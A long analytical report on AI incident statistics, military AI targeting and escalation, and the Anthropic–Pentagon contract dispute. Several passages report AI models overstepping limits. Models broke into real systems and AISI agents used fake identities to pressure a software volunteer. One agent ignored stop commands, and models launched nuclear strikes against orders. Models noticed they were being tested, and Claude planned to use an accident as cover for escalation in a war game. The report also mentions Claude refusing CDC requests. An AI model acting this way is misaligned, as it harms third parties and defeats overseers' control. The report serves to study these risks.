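The usual source for counts of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI reports that the database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly figure stayed under 100 until 2022.

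### How an incident enters the database

Anyone can submit a case, often with a news story as evidence. Human editors check whether AI played a large enough part and number accepted incidents in sequence, so the numbers show how fast the editors are adding cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, and an earlier roundup by Atherton reports 108 for the previous winter.

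| Period | Incidents added | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

Newly added incidents aren't always recent. Of the first 122 incidents in the May to July batch, 47 happened before 2026. At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton had noticed fake videos around its election and worked backwards through the local news. The table therefore can't be used to calculate a 2026 total comparable with the 362 for 2025.

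The true rise is probably larger than 55%, because incidents can be added late and the editors had a year longer to find those from 2024 than those from 2025.

### Incidents per user

No count of AI users covers both years using the same method. The closest is ChatGPT's weekly user count, which was 100 million in late 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The mid-year figures below are estimates that assume steady percentage growth between those dates.

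| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented incidents | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| ChatGPT weekly users, mid-year estimate | 210 million | 620 million | +195% |
| Incidents per million users | 1.1 | 0.58 | −47% |

If users grew in a straight line instead, incidents per user fell by about 38%. On the table's figures, the rate would have stayed level only if the 2025 total were nearly 690, and late additions alone are unlikely to raise it that far.

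This rate is crude because many incidents involve robotaxis or facial recognition, whose use has little to do with ChatGPT's popularity. The average user also gave AI more work, so incidents per task probably fell further than incidents per user.

The fall may have stopped in 2026. Editors added 78% more incidents a month in the latest period than a year earlier, while OpenAI's weekly users grew by about 50%. The backlog could account for the whole difference, so these figures are a reason to watch the rate but not yet evidence that AI has become less safe.

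Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders, so their figures don't depend on press coverage. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share reporting one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The rest, 28% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, had more than five or gave no number, so the average number of incidents may not have risen.

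### Why counts based on news mislead

News-based counts can exaggerate growth, because journalists write more about AI as it spreads. The OECD's monitor, which automatically scans news in many languages, recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. But incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so coverage of AI has grown faster than reports of harm.

The same counts also miss many failures. Companies have little reason to publicise their own, and the database leans towards English-language media. A mistake that made the news in 2023 may go unreported once it has become common. Sometimes even the company responsible doesn't notice a failure when it happens. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into a real computer system during a test in January.

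Counting incidents also doesn't show how severe they were. A system that skipped and misread graduates' names at an Arizona college has one entry in the database, and so does a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort the database's cases by type and severity, because human review can't keep up with the volume. This helps separate trivial cases from grave ones, but unreported cases are still missing.

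### Four ways that scale changes risk

Wider use gives rare failures more chances to happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did) and found no other case as serious.

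Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. If a billion people each gave AI ten tasks a week, failures at that rate would happen about 80 times a week. But the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because these models ran without their usual safeguards and most of the transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such a failure. Anthropic first searched only the 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents there, a rate of one in 47,000. That is about 2,500 times the first rate, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a chance to fail.

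Dependence on the same few suppliers causes failures to happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different AI system, and each system has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. On average, one company is affected per day, and the others can take over its work. If all 1,000 use the same system, the average is unchanged, but all of them are affected at once about every three years. The Microsoft outage of 11 November 2026 followed this pattern. Customers around the world lost email, workplace chat and the Copilot assistant at the same time, although Microsoft says AI did not cause the outage.

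A shared model can also make the same wrong decision many times. According to the database, Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images in July 2026. A human moderator with the same misunderstanding would have banned far fewer users before someone objected.

An AI system with wider permissions can act on its errors, and so do damage that a chatbot limited to writing text could not. In February 2026 an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. In May someone reportedly tricked a trading bot into transferring $200,000 in digital tokens.

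The most worrying example is a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

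| Model | Runs | Runs with actions out of bounds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task within the rules. The 21% therefore can't be used to predict how released models behave. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Any simple failure rate assumes that each use is a separate risk, which isn't true when one agent helps others to misbehave.

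AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, so this was not loss of control. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and general network monitoring, rather than a system designed to watch the test, detected it.

In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, which makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. Other companies' models gave similar results, so switching supplier might not remove the problem.

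Finally, more people can misuse a capable system. After the American retailer Joann Fabrics went bankrupt in January 2025, scammers put up fake versions of its website. Stanford HAI reports that criminals can now copy a real site in minutes, translate it and publish dozens of variations without writing any code. Scams and impersonation were the largest group of incidents added from May to July 2026, at 27 of 148. But lack of skill was only one obstacle to misuse. The 57 people charged in the Taiwanese case had allegedly worked in specialised teams since 2022, so organised crime may be gaining more from AI than lone beginners are.

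### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in November shows how hard it can be to say whether AI caused something. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list these:

| Date | Affected | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Network malfunction |
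| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Only the NSA's outage has a stated connection to AI, and it is indirect. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" properly after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

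If that is right, AI contributed to the outage by doing something useful. It would be fair to count the outage as harm from AI only if we also credited AI with the break-ins that the corrections prevented, which nobody can observe. Microsoft did not explain the purpose of its summer network fix, so AI may have contributed indirectly there too, but there is no evidence that it did. The outages are better evidence of how much depends on a few computer systems than of AI failure.

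### The case that use teaches safety

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that use reveals faults while they are still small. An autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on 9 November 2026, the day its trial service began. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service until investigators could find the cause. Laboratory testing could not have covered every narrow street in the town.

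In response to its test, AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (AISI, 2026), so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

Wider use can also pay for safeguards. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%, and the number of jobs in AI governance grew by 17%, according to Stanford HAI. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have been impractical for human readers, so an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million as suspicious, and one of the company's own models then reviewed those. However, 48% of businesses still cited tight budgets as an obstacle, and 59% cited gaps in knowledge.

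The third benefit is better defence. Besides the PHP flaws, AI helped the security company Calif find a bug in Java, another widely used language, and Java's owner, Oracle, released a fix.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models how far this can go. In the model, the chance of a break-in is the strength of the attack divided by the combined strength of attack and defence. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also finds ways around the defender's AI. In the invented example below, the defender's AI would multiply the defence by four, but the attacker's AI doubles the strength of attacks and halves what the defender's AI adds.

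| Situation | Calculation | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) | 20% |
| Only the defender does | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 3.2) | 6% |
| Only the attacker does | 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8) | 33% |
| Both do | 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 2.0) | 17% |
| Both do, with the defender's AI spread over ten systems | 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.92) | 30% for each system |

Defenders gain a lot from using AI once attackers have it, but much of that gain only offsets what the attackers gained. The last row shows the effect of growth in deployment, since every new AI system is another thing to protect. If defenders make full use of warnings from one system to protect the others, the chance returns to 17% however many systems there are. Bono argues that companies will share too few of these warnings because the benefit goes largely to others, though the paper does not prove this formally.

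In this model, defenders who find their own flaws first reduce the attacker's advantage but don't remove it. Attackers can use a flaw immediately, while defenders have to fix it without breaking anything else. If Clayton's account is right, the NSA's outage is an example of this difficulty.

### Do fixes keep pace with new uses?

One organisation can fix a problem quickly, but fixes spread slowly to others. AISI published its report on 4 August 2026 so that other testers could learn from it. According to the AI Incident Database, in late October agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. At least one of the events took place without Epoch's approval or prior notice. If specialists in AI safety repeat a well-publicised mistake within three months, ordinary companies will probably do no better.

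Invented legal citations are an even older problem, which lawyers have known about since 2023. Fabricated references and similar errors in court filings, policy documents and journalism still made up 19 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, and one involved the leading law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Checking that a case exists before citing it is an easy remedy, but new users keep arriving who haven't learned to do it.

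New abilities can also make old precautions inadequate. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

People who argue that developers learn to make AI safer by deploying it often cite aviation, which became much safer as it grew. But airlines have to report serious accidents, independent investigators examine them, and the number of flights is roughly known. Most uses of AI have no equivalent reporting, investigations or usage counts. Robotaxis come closest, because their operators know how many miles the cars drive.

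Four kinds of data would go a long way towards settling the matter:

- the number of tasks that agents carry out, grouped by what they have permission to do
- serious failures and near misses, which companies would have to report with the date of the event
- the time between the discovery of a fault and its correction everywhere the system is in use
- the error rate of the people or older software that did the same work before

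The most useful single figure would be the share of serious incidents that repeat a known fault. If that share fell while use grew, people would be learning from deployment, but if it held steady or rose, new users would be running into the same faults as earlier ones.

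## What does military use of AI do to errors and escalation?

Armies publish even less about their AI failures than companies do, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate and must rely on a few well-investigated strikes, accounts from insiders, and simulations. In the best-documented American case, AI sped up a mistake people had already made. Claims that AI causes escalation rest mostly on reasoning and war games.

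### Where the human decision falls

| Use | What the AI does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and logistics | Searches images, summarises reports, plans supplies | What to do with the result |
| Target recommendation | Suggests what to attack and in what order | Whether to approve each target |
| Final guidance | Keeps a drone on a target its pilot has picked | What to attack, though the pilot may be unable to call it off |
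| Autonomous attack | Finds, selects and attacks targets | Where, when and against what kind of target to switch the weapon on |

The main American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, covers the first two rows. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how it combines satellite images, radar and other data, suggests targets and helps staff match weapons to them. Work that took hours or days now takes minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it.

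A person using a recommendation system can reject a particular building, whereas a person using an autonomous weapon approves a category of target before anyone knows what the weapon will find. But approving each target may also mean little if the reviewer has no time to check it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made this point to Congress in September 2026.

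### Ukraine and Gaza

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that AI guidance in Ukrainian drones raised the share that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints, that cuts the number of drones needed per hit from about seven to between one and two. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army publishes how often a drone locks on to the wrong thing, so the gain in hits is much better documented than the errors. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said that an American strike on an Iranian school had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

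The main account of AI targeting in Gaza is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

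The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders have been unable to test the 10% figure. But if the officers' account is right, the system itself produced the errors, and commanders accepted them in advance.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the first day, that was an average of one target every 86 seconds or less. This rate doesn't measure how long each target was reviewed, because the United States had compiled lists of fixed targets over decades.

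One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact rather than hit by a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected the mission's report. If the mission is right, the weapon hit the building it was aimed at, but the building had been misidentified as a legitimate target.

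The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so what is known comes from journalists' sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg. Together they describe these failures:

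| Failure | AI's part in it |
|---|---|
| In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, using a tool with no link to the official target database | None |
| Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | None |
| Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day | Passed on the old error |
| Some staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations | Contributed |
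| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts | None known |

Early reports attributed almost none of the error to AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the mistake was probably due to common human error rather than new technology, and Albergotti's sources agreed. Bloomberg's later sources, who took part in the internal review, said Maven played a larger role. Both accounts trace the strike to the same outdated record, so it is best classified as a human error that an AI-assisted process failed to catch.

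The school might well have been hit without Maven, since the site was probably already on the list. But a slower process would have struck fewer places on the first day, and a shorter list would have left more time to check each one. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available to review targets is "exceedingly small". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which applies whether or not AI was involved.

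AI may contribute to a mistaken strike even when it identifies an object correctly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs a possible example from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's image recognition spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was deciding that the people inside were enemies, but the commander might not have faced that decision without the detection.

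Militaries also make such errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. A fair test of AI would compare mistaken strikes per target with and without it, but no military has published those figures.

### How a crisis could escalate

The simplest way military AI can increase errors and escalation is by speeding up attacks. If one side can find and strike targets in minutes, the other has to respond before it loses its forces. It therefore consults fewer people or lets software respond, so there is less time to discover that an alarm is false. In 2003 an American Patriot battery, a largely automated air defence system that predates today's AI, classified a returning British jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had little time to check before they fired, and both airmen in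 the jet were killed.

Automated systems can also react to each other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times its rival's. Both programs worked as designed, but each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23.7 million before people stepped in.

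Automated military systems can produce Richardson's arms-race spiral, in which each side responds to the other's buildup, at machine speed. Suppose two countries' border systems each respond by launching 10% more drones than the other has in the air. If the first launch is ten drones, the 25th reply will be more than 100, perhaps within half an hour. A limit on launches would stop the spiral, but each side would have to set one before the crisis.

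The same speed makes signals easier to misread. A government that moves forces as a warning relies on its rival to recognise the move as limited. If software chose the move, or a fault enlarged it, the rival sees only the result and may respond as though the government had intended it.

Using uncrewed weapons carries less political risk because no pilot can be killed or captured, so a government may send drones where it would not have sent a crew. But losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed weapons may therefore cause more small clashes while making each one less likely to escalate.

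Fear of a first strike is probably the most dangerous mechanism. Suppose a state expects damage of 100 if its enemy strikes first, 60 if it strikes first, and none if neither attacks. Striking first reduces the expected damage only if the state thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. If AI finds more of the enemy's hidden missile launchers, so that the damage after striking first falls to 30, that threshold drops to 30%. The enemy can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to strike early.

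### War games with language models

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by letting language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. In its simulations, five models each ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, with ten runs of each scenario. All the models escalated at first, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases, often suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

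In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, across seven kinds of crisis. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of one game against itself.

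| Highest level reached, out of 14 sides | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of all-out nuclear attack or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The top row may overstate actual use, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above tactical use, so the threat alone counts as crossing the tactical-use threshold. Still, no model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing.

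Payne also built accidents into the games that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident was told about it. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though the model had already chosen extreme actions. In another game, Claude planned to use an accident as cover for escalating further with deliberate nuclear posturing, since its opponent couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate move.

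GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold far more often with a deadline (all eight sides) than without one (one of six). This fits the argument about time pressure, but the crises with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from those differences. A deadline on the last turn also isn't quite the same as having only minutes to think.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and wording and repeating each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

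Part of the difference is that Payne's models had many turns in which to escalate. At 2% per turn, a player would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 27% of games of average length. But Payne's models reached the tactical threshold or higher on 32 of 42 sides, or 76%, so the set-up of the contest probably also made them escalate more.

The answers in the benchmark were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. For a commander, this instability may be a bigger problem than the average answer, because asking the same question again can produce different advice. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' doctrines.

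None of these results predicts what real leaders would do. Payne's models played assigned characters, some risk-tolerant or unpredictable, and at least one scenario stated that the opportunity might not come again. The models faced no personal danger and had no cabinet, allies or generals to argue with. The benchmark allowed only fixed answers and had no human comparison group. An earlier US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that result also varied with the scenario. Developers have since replaced all the models tested in these studies.

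Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the games are mainly useful as tests of the advice models would give. A model that rarely suggests concessions could narrow the options officials consider, but none of these studies measured how officials respond to such advice.

### The case that military AI lowers risk

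Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software that compared old images with new ones, or checked targets against public maps, might have flagged the site for a person to review. This is the best argument for military AI, because such software would address the exact cause of the error. The United States could have used such a system but apparently didn't.

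There is little evidence that AI has made strikes safer in practice. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Even if civilian deaths rose, as the headline claims, AI did not necessarily cause the rise, since the intensity and location of the fighting also affect deaths. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don’t get them".

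More use can outweigh better accuracy, as in the accident formula. If AI cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 2% to 1% but raises the number of strikes from 300 a day to 1,000, mistaken strikes rise from six a day to ten.

The claim that AI keeps soldiers out of danger is better supported. A drone operator can work far from the target, and in Ukraine units need fewer flights per hit because guidance has improved. But this benefit goes to the side with the drones, and it also makes force easier to use.

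Better warning systems could reduce the risk of accidental war, if people keep treating alarms with suspicion. Suppose a real attack comes once in 100,000 days and a warning system nearly always detects it, but also gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Only about 9% of alarms are real. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, half are real. The other half are still false, so a commander who starts to trust every alarm could be more dangerous than one who doubted the old system.

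Deterrence is the hardest benefit to test, because nobody can observe attacks that did not happen. An enemy that expects to lose its forces within hours may decide not to start a war. But AI software is harder to display than missiles, and revealing how it works helps a rival defeat it. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, though this is weak evidence about human governments.

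The Iran war is weak evidence too, because the United States and Israel attacked first, but it does count against the idea that faster targeting brings quick victory. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for success.

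### What grows with the budget

More money buys more sensors, drones and recommended targets, so a force can carry out more strikes and field more automated systems that could encounter those of a rival. Spending on sensors and analysis also makes hidden missiles easier to find, which adds to the fear of a first strike even if every operator is careful. Higher spending also reduces soldiers' exposure to danger.

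Errors depend more on how armies use the systems than on the software itself. The same software can produce 1,000 targets for quick approval or check an existing target list for schools. Commanders decide how long reviewers have, whether specialists in civilian harm see the list, and whether anyone studies the results. They can also require a person to confirm an automated response, though that rule becomes harder to keep if a rival doesn't have one.

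Some safeguards, such as accurate target records, also cost money. The main US target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, even though a congressional watchdog reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The United States bought faster targeting before repairing the records, which increases the number of old errors that reach commanders as recommendations.

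After the Minab strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Those changes address the right weakness, but outsiders cannot tell whether they work because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

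## What happens to safety limits when the military is the customer?

The Pentagon now wants its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop two limits, the Pentagon labelled it a security risk and shut it out of military contracts. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted lawful-use terms with weaker limits or none, so safety depends more on the Pentagon's own rules and testers.

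### The contract and the two refusals

The fullest public record of the dispute is a federal trial court ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

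These limits were written down, but Anthropic had no practical way to enforce them. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivery. If an officer had broken the rules, the company would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

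Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, by Anthropic's chief executive, the company offered to help improve the models' reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. Anthropic's objection could disappear as models become more reliable.

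The objection to mass surveillance could get stronger. Anthropic called it a violation of fundamental rights and told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might legally buy location records and search them with software. If the software can combine millions of records into a profile of each person, the result is close to mass surveillance even though each step was legal.

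### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, not Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic agreed that companies should not make operational decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive argued that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use, not particular operations, but the Pentagon still considered them a veto.

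There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing a swarm of drones cannot wait for a company's approval. If every supplier wrote its own limits, commanders would also have to remember which software allowed which mission. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

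The government pointed to two incidents, neither of which is strong evidence. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. The underlying worry doesn't depend on these incidents, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour during training, and the customer's tests may not reveal every refusal in advance.

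The weak point in the Pentagon's case is the word "lawful". No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main restriction on them is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argue in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that existing law does not protect Americans from AI surveillance. The principle that elected government should set the limits is sound, but Congress has set few on these two uses. Until it sets more, "any lawful use" mostly leaves the decision to the executive branch.

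### From deadline to label

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential, even though the first treated it as a danger to national security.

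Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that the ban, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on.

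The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. That day, Michael emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

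| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
| Law behind the label | A Pentagon procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the label lawful? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

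The California court found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo in which it complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court also found it hard to reconcile the label with Michael's email, or with later talks about using Anthropic's Mythos.

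In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the exclusion. The judges reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. After the dispute over the military operation, they reasoned, the Pentagon could not be certain that Claude would perform as needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

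The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement, since it is easier to show that "any person" might interfere with a system than that "an adversary" might. But it can't explain why the courts reached opposite findings about the government's motive. The California court's evidence of motive seems stronger for the bans announced on social media, which went far beyond what either law allows. The D.C. Circuit's explanation fits the narrower exclusion better, because the Pentagon had insisted on its contract term for months.

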